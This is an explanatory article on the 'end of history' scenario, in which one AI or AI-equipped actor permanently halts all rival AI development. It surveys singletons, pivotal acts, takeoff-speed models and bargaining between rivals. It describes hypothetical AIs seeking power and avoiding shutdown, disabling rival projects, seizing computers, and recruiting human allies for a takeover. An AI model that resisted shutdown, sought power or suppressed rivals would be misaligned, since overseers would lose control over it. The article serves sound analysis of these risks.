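# Could one AI stop all others from being built? The "end of history" scenario and its assumed mechanisms

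## What is the scenario, and where does the idea come from?

Several companies and governments are now competing to build powerful AI, and the lead passes between them. The "end of history" scenario is the prediction that this competition will end once one project's AI is advanced enough for the AI, or the people who control it, to stop everyone else from building anything comparable indefinitely. This halt would apply to everyone except the actor who imposes it. Most versions of the scenario involve superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task.

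Critics say that people usually assume the prediction rather than argue for it. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), an essay against the idea, calls it implicit and often explicit in debates about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals that people intend. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) finds the same assumption in talk of a national-security "AI race" and in the early case for investing in AI companies, since both depend on the idea that the winner can keep its advantage forever. The essay also notes that many writers on the economics of advanced AI instead picture many independent AIs trading under existing law, because wealth and property mean little if one agent decides who gets what. Neither essay measures how common these views are, so their claims about this are impressions.

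### Four terms

Four terms used in writing on the subject overlap but differ in meaning. A decisive strategic advantage is a capability, a pivotal act is an action, a singleton is a form of political order, and lock-in is a state of the world.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. Bostrom's least obvious example is a moral code that tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, the rest benefit from joining. The whole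 world might then act on one set of rules without anyone conquering it.

A singleton also doesn't have to govern closely. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that people barely notice in daily life, which enforces a few background conditions and leaves the rest to them. A ban on rival AI could be one of those conditions, or the only one, but a singleton with the power to impose a ban might not use it. A world republic, for example, might license many laboratories and supervise them all.

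A decisive strategic advantage, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a technological and strategic superiority large enough for complete world domination. An actor can have one without using it. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale points to the early Cold War, when only the United States had atomic weapons and practical means of delivering them. Several hawks, including senior officers, urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. Eisenhower balked at the number of people it would kill, and the opportunity dwindled. It is doubtful that the American lead would ever have been enough for world domination, but the case shows a state letting a very large advantage lapse.

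Pimpale therefore includes willingness in the definition. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage when it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while continuing its own development. This is close to the scenario itself. The reasoning is that an actor who can freeze all rivals and keep advancing will eventually dominate, even if its initial lead is small. Under this definition, the advantage also depends on who holds it. A weapon that would kill almost all of humanity might suit a terrorist group, but it gives a democracy no advantage because a democracy would never use it.

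This definition does not fully match the scenario. Pimpale's actor keeps others from *stronger* technology, whereas the end of history requires keeping them from comparable AI, which is a tighter restriction. The definition also sets no duration, although Pimpale assumes a permanent halt when arguing for it. Pimpale also counts an enforceable treaty as a possible route, in which countries would set up a joint AI project, punish defectors severely, and so give the advantage to the project's collective leadership. This route is "unilateral" only if one treats the leadership as a single actor.

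Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment theory, uses the term for actions that make a large positive difference a billion years later. Researchers once used "pivotal" for catastrophes too, but by late 2021 they had narrowed it to good events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely. The usual example is an aligned AI shutting down all other AI projects. The entry also lists making people far more intelligent, and copying human researchers into computers and running them so fast that they have centuries to work on alignment. Another example is a limited AI that prevents the rise of all hostile superintelligences, "in the nice case, only temporarily". A temporary act of this kind falls short of the end of history by design, since others may build AI afterwards.

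People disagree about how short a delay can count as a pivotal act. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* objects to stretching the term to cover anything that puts off advanced AI for a few years or decades. One commenter replied there that six years could be enough if a second plan needs only six years to succeed. A delay alone does not count, because nothing comes of the time. Another commenter wanted to drop the term, arguing that it nudges people towards heroic acts, when complex systems such as nuclear power plants mostly become safe through many layers of defence. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* proposes a related alternative, in which many people and institutions bring about the change through many acts. This requires more coordination but, the essay argues, involves less extreme risks.

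Lock-in is a state of the world whose main features become stable for a very long time and very hard to reverse. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for superintelligence, links lock-in to unequal power, where a more capable newcomer rebuilds its surroundings to suit itself and the earlier inhabitants cannot undo the result. Competition among many AIs could also fix the course of the world as firmly as any singleton could. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* describes how this competition might drive out AIs that devote effort to human welfare, since rivals that devote none would expand faster.

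### The name

"End of history" recalls the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who argued in 1989 that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. He meant that the contest between political systems would end because no rival to liberal democracy still had a convincing claim, though events would continue. In the AI scenario, the contest ends because the winner blocks its rivals, who may still want what it has.

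Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, drew on Fukuyama in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Amodei hoped that a coalition of democracies could turn superiority in AI into a durable advantage, and called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union dissolved. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* describes the essay as a vision of perhaps securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies. This outcome is milder than stopping all other AIs from being built, because autocracies could still build AI as long as they stayed behind. Amodei later wrote a companion essay on the risks. Its central demand, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries, which might limit how a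 coalition could keep its position.

"End of history" is not an established term for the scenario. A reader's comment in the magazine Persuasion uses the phrase for a different worry, that democracies will adopt authoritarian methods to control AI. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* calls a future with one AI in charge of everything "AI monotheism".

### How the idea developed

The scenario's main mechanism comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British mathematician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine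 would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile. However, he was comparing the machine with humans and was not considering rival machines. The "last invention" would make further human inventions unnecessary, which is very different from preventing them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, added rival AIs to the scenario in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001). He asked what would happen if one AI after another passed the human level and each became the foundation of its own independent community. Most might be benevolent, but with enough of them, one would eventually be an aggressor that absorbs everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Perfect defences would create a different problem, because a cruel AI could torture its own population and nobody could intervene.

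Yudkowsky's answer was the "Sysop Scenario", named after the system operator of a computer network. An AI would act as the operating system for the whole Solar System, and later for all of human space. Communities could perhaps run on top of it under their own rules. The Sysop would step in if someone tried to assimilate their neighbours or to create a mind on a home computer and torment it, but Yudkowsky hoped it would otherwise stay out of the way. He described how this would come about in a single sentence, in which the AI develops nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) by the fastest route, turns itself into the Sysop, sweeps the Earth with tiny machines, and offers each person a share of the Solar System. Yudkowsky expected a benevolent AI to choose this role itself if the dangers proved real, and to have no reason to otherwise; he did not ask programmers to build it.

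Objections came within months. In December 2001, Jeff Bone (2001) argued on a mailing list for enthusiasts of the subject that people could never agree on what a "most perfect universe" is, and that safety always trades off against liberty. He also argued that physical limits on simulation would keep any overseer from foreseeing every disaster. Yet he thought it "unavoidable" that some superhuman power would take over, and disputed only what that power could or should do.

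Bostrom's 2005 essay gave the idea a more general form, in which an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up. Bostrom also judged it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, based partly on the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. That forecast is much broader than the end of history, because it could also come true if a world government grew slowly out of the United Nations, without an AI race or a winner who shuts out the losers.

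In 2014, the year *Superintelligence* came out, the essayist Scott Alexander published *Meditations on Moloch*, which states the appeal of one AI stopping all others more openly than most texts. "Moloch" is Alexander's name for competition that erodes everything people value. Alexander expected ruin if several AIs improved themselves at once. But if the process ran fast enough, one entity would get so far ahead that it could "permanently" suppress all competition, including competition for its own position. If that entity were on humanity's side, the destructive competition would end.

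Arbital's 2015 entry on pivotal acts returns to the deck of cards analogy. The aces are good (red) or bad (black) superintelligences, and cards are dealt until an ace or some other card ends the deal. One possible card is a joker that permanently prevents any ace from appearing, which Arbital classes as hugely significant and "not necessarily good". The entry also describes a limited AI with a narrower job than Yudkowsky's 2001 Sysop, which would oversee the Solar System. The limited AI only has to keep hostile superintelligences from arising for as long as people need.

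The idea has since moved into national policy. Pimpale attributes much of this to *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, which forecasts a race between the United States and China and an American project modeled on the Manhattan Project. Early theorists believed the winner would take everything because they expected a fast takeoff, in which AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it within hours or weeks, so almost any lead would be enough. The belief has persisted without that assumption. Pimpale expects takeoff with current methods to take months or years, with several projects advancing at the same time.

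### Who would impose the halt

Four versions of the scenario are in circulation, and an argument that works for one can fail for another.

In the darkest version, the AI that stops all others is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals nobody intended. Arbital's example is a machine that values paperclips and converts everything within reach into them. It would end rival AI projects by killing everyone who could run them. A less destructive AI might still stop human projects because the next one could produce a competitor.

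The Sysop is an aligned AI acting for humanity, and Alexander hopes for the same kind of AI. The AI itself decides whether and how to impose a halt, and it has to do so without wrecking what it is meant to protect. Acting "for humanity" is also ambiguous. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* allows that such an AI might take its values from humanity's collective interest or from one "reasonably selfless human", and these could lead to very different worlds.

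A limited AI controlled by its operators would carry out a bounded task and leave the larger decisions to people. One task writers mention is melting computer chips. The appeal is safety, since an AI with a narrow job might not need to understand human values in full. As Arbital explains, the difficulty is that most tasks that would change enough demand broad abilities, whereas a rock with a correct sum painted on it is perfectly safe but changes nothing. Stopping other AIs this way also depends on a small group of people, who must keep control of the system and agree on what to do once the task is complete.

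Finally, a state or an alliance could use AI to gain an advantage over others and then forbid them to catch up. It would have an army, a budget and diplomats, but its voters or generals might refuse. Pimpale also asks whether a military coup, or even a rogue employee with a few hours' access, could do the same.

One version of the scenario can turn into another. A government that believes it commands its AI may have built a misaligned one, and a limited AI may prove less limited than its operators thought. There could also be more than one winner. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* cites the scenario *AI 2027*, which has a branch where the leading American AI makes a deal with its Chinese rival and the two divide the world.

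### The chain of premises

*Paths to singleton*, a conceptual framework for the subject, summarizes the scenario by claiming that any established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress the creation of similarly powerful agents. It adds that singletons are always stable. These claims cover only established singletons, and a project that has just pulled ahead of its competitors is not yet one. Six conditions must hold for that lead to result in a lasting halt to the creation of similarly powerful agents.

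1. The leader has the will to stop every other project, and acts on it.
2. Its lead is long enough to finish the job before a rival reaches the same level.
3. Its reach extends to whatever others would need in order to build comparable AI, wherever in the world that is.
4. It has means that work, whether by force, sabotage, money, persuasion or law.
5. Rivals who see the attempt coming fail to prevent it.
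6. The halt endures against new discoveries, evasion and changes within the leader itself.

These premises depend on one another. A longer lead leaves time for slower methods, and a leader that can work in secret gives its rivals less to react to. A treaty makes a large lead less necessary, but many governments must agree to it at once, and it lasts only while they enforce it. If the lead is too short, the likely result is a multipolar world, in which several AIs or AI-equipped powers of comparable strength coexist. If every premise holds except endurance, the world gets a pause, which is all that Arbital's "nice case" requires.

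## Why would the leader want to stop everyone else?

A project that pulls ahead in AI could sell its product and leave everyone else alone. Stopping the others takes effort and carries risks, so the leader needs a strong reason to try. An AI with its own goals, a group of cautious operators and a government would each have a different reason.

### An AI with goals of its own

The argument about AI starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems will both do worse if someone switches them off, changes their goals or takes their resources. A second superintelligence might be able to do these things to the first even if humans could not, so a rival AI is one of the few dangers the first would have reason to act against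 early.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would want to stop people from building another. People who have built one can build a second if they keep their freedom and their computers, and the second might be a real threat. Even if the two made peace, the first would have to share, and "why split the galaxy with a rival superintelligence if you don't have to?" It would therefore look for a way to take away people's computers, along with their nuclear weapons. It wouldn't need to hate anyone, but it would need to want more than half a galaxy could provide. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that it would, because an AI with a large mix of preferences probably has at least one that it could always satisfy slightly better with a little more matter or energy.

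This argument moves quickly from what would be useful to an AI to what the AI would do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily destroy every competing state, since it may place at least a modest value on the people who live in them.

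These objections are strongest against a violent halt and weaken as the available means become milder. An AI with some concern for people might refuse to kill them but still think it acceptable to disable a few data centres.

Several researchers have tried to prove that AIs would seek power. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that moves between states of the world and collects a reward in each. For any assignment of rewards, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states will favour a move that keeps more states within reach as will favour a move that keeps fewer. Shutdown is a single state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. Turner's team conjectured, but didn't prove, that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of every other agent, which comes close to a motive for suppressing rivals.

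Thorstad responds by imagining that designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states in which the agent only counts sheep. By the same theorem, the agent would then tend to choose Dreamland. Either designers can remove the danger this way, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

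Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea but finds that it often predicts nothing. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. A second option lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants to avoid one outcome and likes the other nine will choose the first option, because it guarantees a good outcome and the second gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the second option, because it gives that outcome a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Neither option gives more power regardless of the agent's goals, so knowing that an agent wants power isn't enough to predict its choice.

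The exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney shows that this would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, whatever their goals, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. In a multipolar world, where nobody can hope for such power, the argument is much less predictive. The same AI might therefore want to stop its rivals when it is far ahead but tolerate them when it is not. Shared goals would also weaken the motive. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any of them could have any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza and no reason to disempower the others.

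### Operators who fear the next AI

People who control a well-behaved AI may want a halt because they fear what somebody else will build. Building a safe but limited AI might not reassure them. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Voice assistants, built for customers who have no use for anything more general, are ordinary cards. The dealing continues however many of them appear, because the research behind them keeps producing stronger systems. Dealing one percent more slowly doesn't help either, since the same aces are still in the deck. A careful team's safe but limited AI is also just another ordinary card, unless the team uses it to change the course of AI development.

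A leader could greatly improve the odds of a good outcome without stopping everyone else. In Arbital's card-game analogy, where red aces stand for good outcomes, a card also counts as pivotal if it raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90%. Operators who discovered a reliable method of alignment might therefore do more good by giving it away than by stopping anyone.

The analogy also assumes part of its conclusion, because the dealing ends at the first ace, which means that the first superintelligence shuts out all later ones. If the dealing continued, each ace had a 90% chance of being red, and one black ace meant ruin, the chance of getting through ten aces safely would be about 35%. The case for a halt is strong under those rules, but much weaker if several good superintelligences could contain a bad one.

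A benevolent AI might also take on this role without any operator asking, as Yudkowsky expected of the Sysop. A commenter on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's book, argued that such an AI could let others exist and intervene only when one became too powerful.

### States and the dominance doctrine

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", a set of beliefs it attributes to the writings of Aschenbrenner, Amodei and others. According to these beliefs, AI will eventually do most AI research, and progress will then accelerate so much that even a small lead keeps growing. The doctrine also holds that the leader will use its AI to develop new weapons and defences, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, or missile defences that undermine nuclear deterrence. The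 leader can then easily neutralise its opponents and stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force.

Fear alone could lead a government that accepts this reasoning to want to stop everyone else. If the winner can disarm all other countries, a country that holds back may be disarmed, and a country that wins has good reason to make sure the race never restarts. The reasoning also assumes that the winner can control its superintelligence. People who expect humanity to lose control of it hold what Amadori and colleagues call the "extinction doctrine", and they believe winning the race offers no protection.

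The writers quoted in support of the doctrine agree more about the value of being first than about what the leader should do next. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, but he would offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for a non-proliferation regime. Amodei's "eternal 1991" doesn't require a halt at all. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is the source of the comparison between a country with sole possession of superintelligence and the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, but it also warns that such a monopoly could sustain "an unshakable totalitarian regime". The doctrine combines ideas from these different writers, and few of the people quoted for it openly propose to shut down every foreign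 programme by force.

The scenario also has commercial versions, such as an Anthropic pitch to investors predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. That prediction looks doubtful, since the lead still shifts among several companies.

### What holds human leaders back

A leader with a motive to stop everyone else may not act on it, as American restraint after 1945 suggests. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks why human leaders might leave a decisive advantage unused and whether the same reasons would restrain an AI. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises the argument.

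Humans dislike large gambles. Few people would stake everything they own on a fifty-fifty chance of doubling it, and few states would risk all their territory for a one-in-ten chance of ten times as much. Both bets return the stake on average, so someone who values each extra dollar less than the last should refuse them. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would be indifferent, and would accept if the odds were even slightly better.

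Many people also refuse to do certain things whatever the gain, or stop once they have enough. Leaders know that revolutions often disappoint the people who make them, which discourages irreversible steps. Bostrom thinks an AI might lack these scruples and see the consequences more clearly.

Conspirators have to fear each other. If sixty people in a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the other forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can later exclude the remaining twenty-five, and so on. So each of the original hundred has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that acts as a single agent doesn't have this problem.

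The last restraint is the harm conquest would cause, and the difference between humans and AIs matters least here. Conquest by nuclear war would have been monstrous even when only the United States had nuclear weapons. A country that could easily disarm all others without hurting anyone would be much more tempted. Superior technology could therefore weaken a human government's restraint too.

Bostrom's contrast depends on what kind of AI comes first. One that inherited human caution from its training might be as reluctant as a human leader to stop everyone else. A very capable AI also doesn't have to be a single agent. Grace points out that different parties may control different copies, which would then serve different interests even if their combined abilities exceeded humanity's.

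### Rules that developers write for their models

Soldiers and officials who refuse orders limit what a ruler can do. If AI took over their work, this check would disappear unless the AI could refuse too. Anthropic gives this reason in its constitution, published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. Under the constitution, Claude should never help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or other institutions can hold the power to account, and whether those involved act openly.

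OpenAI said in the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, that it wouldn't allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. It also told the models not to pursue self-preservation or resource accumulation as ends in themselves, an attempt to rule out some of the convergent goals directly.

A model that followed Anthropic's rules would refuse to help a company secretly disable all its competitors, but it might help enforce a treaty that many parliaments had ratified. The hard case is an elected government that orders a halt to foreign programmes, because it has legitimate authority at home but the people it would stop never voted for it.

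Such documents are better evidence of what a company wants than of what its models would do. Training can produce goals that fit the training examples and fail elsewhere. Thorstad cites a simple agent that was supposed to open chests with keys but learned to hoard the keys. He expects such failures to become rarer as systems grow more capable. He also reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give people tumours to speed up the research. But a model gives up nothing by refusing in a chat, and Thorstad accepts that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to say so. No model has yet had a real opportunity to stop all its rivals. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and a government that wanted a more obedient AI could train one without any such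 rule.

### Selling, bargaining and merging

Even a leader without scruples might prefer trading with its rivals to stopping them. In a contribution to Grace's guide, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observes that small groups with a new technology usually sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. Grace adds that a lone inventor of writing would have been unwise to hoard it for a power grab. War is a partial exception, since selling technology may strengthen an enemy, but Christiano expects even warring powers to share it with their allies.

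Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance. A rival makes the future less certain, which is a reason to remove it, but the outcome of an attack is uncertain too. As Thorstad reports, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans could reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. The same could be true of disempowering other AIs.

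To see when a deal is better than a fight, suppose the leader and a rival could divide something worth 1 in total. In a fight, the leader would win all of it with probability *p*, and fighting would cause losses worth *a* to the leader and *b* to the rival. The leader can then expect *p* − *a* from a fight, and the rival 1 − *p* − *b*. Any deal that gives the leader more than *p* − *a* but less than *p* + *b* is better for both. For example, if the leader has a 90% chance of winning and a fight would cause each side losses worth 0.05, both gain from any deal that gives the leader between 85% and 95% of the total.

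Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of two AIs splitting the galaxy in half therefore fits rivals of about equal strength. A leader far ahead would have to give up much less, and its offer would shrink to nothing as its victory became certain and its expected losses from fighting became negligible. The arithmetic also depends on the leader valuing resources in proportion to their amount. An AI that could get most of what it wants from a small share would have more reason to settle, because a fight would put that share at risk.

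Humans often fight even when a deal would leave both sides better off, because they misjudge each other's strength or don't trust each other's promises. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him, since the Americans weren't even willing to share their milking machines. China could respond the same way to Aschenbrenner's offer. Promises are especially hard to trust when the balance of power is shifting. A rival that expects to grow stronger can't easily commit to keeping today's terms, so the leader may prefer to strike first.

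AIs might overcome this problem by inspecting each other's code or by merging, perhaps by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Each would have to be sure that the code it saw was the code the other was running, and that it understood what goals the code contained. Humans still find this very difficult with today's systems, though a superintelligence might not.

Even if two AIs bargained and agreed on their shares, a third would threaten both, and they could cooperate to stop anyone else from building one. A leader also can't bargain with an AI that doesn't exist yet. It can only pay or threaten the people who might build one, who have much less to bargain with until they succeed.

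## How large a lead would it need?

A project that wants to stop all others must finish doing so before the second project catches up. Its lead is the time the second project needs to reach the capability the first has now. That lead must be long enough for the first project to get far enough ahead to have effective means of stopping the others, and then to use them.

### A model of two projects

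Let *A* stand for a project's AI capability, and suppose that it grows according to the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ

The left side is the speed of progress. The constant *k* sets the general pace, and the exponent *p* describes how much existing capability helps produce more. More capable AI can do more research, which raises *p*, but the remaining discoveries get harder to find, which lowers it. A second project follows the same path, a time *D* behind.

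If *p* is 1, capability grows exponentially and doubles in a fixed time *T*. The leader is always ahead by as many doublings as fit into its lead, so it is 2^(*D*/*T*) times as capable as the follower. This ratio stays the same over time, but it depends heavily on the pace of progress:

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 8 times |
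| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 64 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 4,096 times |

If *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With *p* = ½, for example, capability can grow as the square of the time since the start. A leader three months ahead is then four times as capable as its follower in month 6, 1.8 times as capable in month 12 and 1.1 times as capable after five years.

If *p* is above 1, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. With *p* = 2, the ratio is 1 + *D*/*r*, where *r* is the time left before that date. A three-month lead makes the leader 1.25 times as capable a year before the date, 4 times a month before and 91 times a day before. Real capability can't become infinite, so growth has to level off, and the follower reaches the same level three months later. The leader is therefore greatly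 superior for only about as long as its original lead, and has to act within that time.

Nobody knows how many times as capable as its rival the leader would have to be to halt that rival's development. If the answer were a thousand, the leader would need to be about ten doublings ahead. With *p* = 1, that means a lead of five years if capability doubles every six months, or ten months if it doubles every month. If being three times as capable were enough, those leads would shrink to about nine and a half months and seven weeks. The leader would also need time to act. If that required six months of building or inspecting things, a five-month lead would be too short however fast the AI improved.

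### What the model leaves out

The two projects in the model never steal from each other. In reality, a rival that stole the leader's trained AI could erase most of the lead in a day. Bostrom expected even a project that closely monitored the leader to take months to switch to the leader's approach. A commenter on Grace's reading guide objected that a government with access to the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the code might depend on particular hardware, and that the government might be slow to accept that its own approach was losing.

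Competitors can copy an AI system quickly without stealing anything. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the announcement alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The announcement included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, from which competitors could learn that the approach worked. Competitors can also buy access to a model and train their own models on its answers.

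Both projects may also depend on the same suppliers. If the leader has to wait a year for a new generation of chips, the follower can use that year to catch up. A follower with more chips has a larger *k* and could overtake.

Finally, capability is different from power. A project could be far ahead in designing algorithms and have no army or factories. But a modest advantage can be enough against a divided opponent. A few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires, although commenters on Grace's guide pointed out that they also took leaders hostage, brought diseases they were immune to, and gained many local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the work on *AI 2027*, replied that an AI could find allies too. Its takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them.

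### How fast could takeoff be?

Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, and moderate if it lasts months or years. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth either kind requires is much more extreme than it sounds. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Growth in Bostrom's model is instead hyperbolic, as in the equation above when *p* is greater than 1. The first doubling takes seven and a half months, but by month 17.9 intelligence is a thousand times its starting level, and the formula reaches infinity at month 18.

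Thorstad thinks that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, because rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model that extrapolated the hyperbolic growth of the world's population predicted an infinite population by 2026. Research also tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers' research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so they kept up Moore's law, a doubling of capacity every two years, only by spending far more on research.

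The chip figures can also support the other side. Chip capacity that doubles every two years grows about three million times in 43 years, while the research effort behind each doubling rose only eighteenfold. If AI did the research, and the amount of research grew in proportion to its capability, effort would easily outpace the rising difficulty and *p* would be above 1. But this argument assumes that research needs little besides thinking.

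AI research also needs experiments, and today's are slow. Early theorists imagined an AI that thought at the speed of a computer processor, taking billions of steps a second, and improved itself within seconds or hours. Current models produce at most a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, and training a successor often takes three to six months. If every round of self-improvement needs a new training run, a leader three months ahead may not finish one round before its rival reaches the leader's starting point.

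The returns on extra effort also seem to diminish. According to scaling laws, which relate a model's errors to the resources used in training, developers have to keep doubling the resources to get the same further improvement. Algorithms have improved at a fairly steady rate while the field has grown rapidly, which suggests that steady progress takes more and more research. However capable an AI is, new chips and power stations still take months or years to build.

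A decisive lead looks unlikely in a close race with current methods, because capability would have to double in much less time than the lead lasts. However, future methods may be faster. Developers can already improve the software around a model without retraining it, and an AI that learned new skills as it worked might not have to wait for the next training run.

Even a project that can't win has some influence over the length of the lead. By staying close behind, it leaves any winner less time to act.

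### Could a slow takeoff still produce a winner?

In his contribution to Grace's 2014 guide, Christiano estimated that a small project with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even then, it would produce only about $10 trillion a year, when the world produced around $80 trillion. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

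A commenter replied that a project doesn't need to control half the world economy if it controls the right part. Controlling the armies of the northern hemisphere, for example, might be more than enough. A project that aimed only to prevent certain developments would need even less. To stop rivals from building an AI, it might be enough to control one narrow resource that they all need.

Christiano answered that AI seemed better suited to productive work than to war, so governments would be more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the reverse. He thought the most realistic route was a sudden change in what resources are worth. If AI research quickly became the most valuable thing in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was unlikely too, because it would have to surprise almost everyone.

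In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a lead could be decisive even if takeoff lasted years. Military technology changed so fast after the Industrial Revolution that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could probably have conquered the world. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster than that, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

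Kokotajlo withdrew this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; "DSA" stands for decisive strategic advantage) because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose two identical cars accelerate onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If most of the acceleration instead comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the first car gains a little more distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks sharply. Public research is like the wind because it speeds up everyone.

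Faster progress reduces the lead a project needs, but it also reduces the lead it has. If a leader has three years' worth of secret ideas and public research then makes everyone ten times faster, its rivals can develop the same ideas in less than four months. Kokotajlo still thought that a single company could gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He also imagined a company using its technology to gain control of its government through lobbying and activism, which would need a much smaller advantage than defeating it in a war.

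How much the lead shrinks depends on how quickly secrets get out. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that people leak and spy at ordinary human speed, so if China were progressing at 100 times the normal pace, its ideas wouldn't reach the United States 100 times faster. This is a good argument about ideas that people have to learn and pass on, but it is weaker for trained models, since a thief could copy one in hours and use it without understanding how it works.

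Forethought considers whether a country could become dominant through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Once AI and robots can do every kind of work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, which produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger, like capability growth in the model above with *p* = 2, and the largest economy would pull further and further ahead of the others. Most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth this much.

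Trade makes it harder for one country to pull away. If the United States had 25% of the world economy and all other countries traded with each other, together they would outgrow it. To pull away, a country would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is possible, because Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise relative to the rest of the world would take the United States to about 70% of world output.

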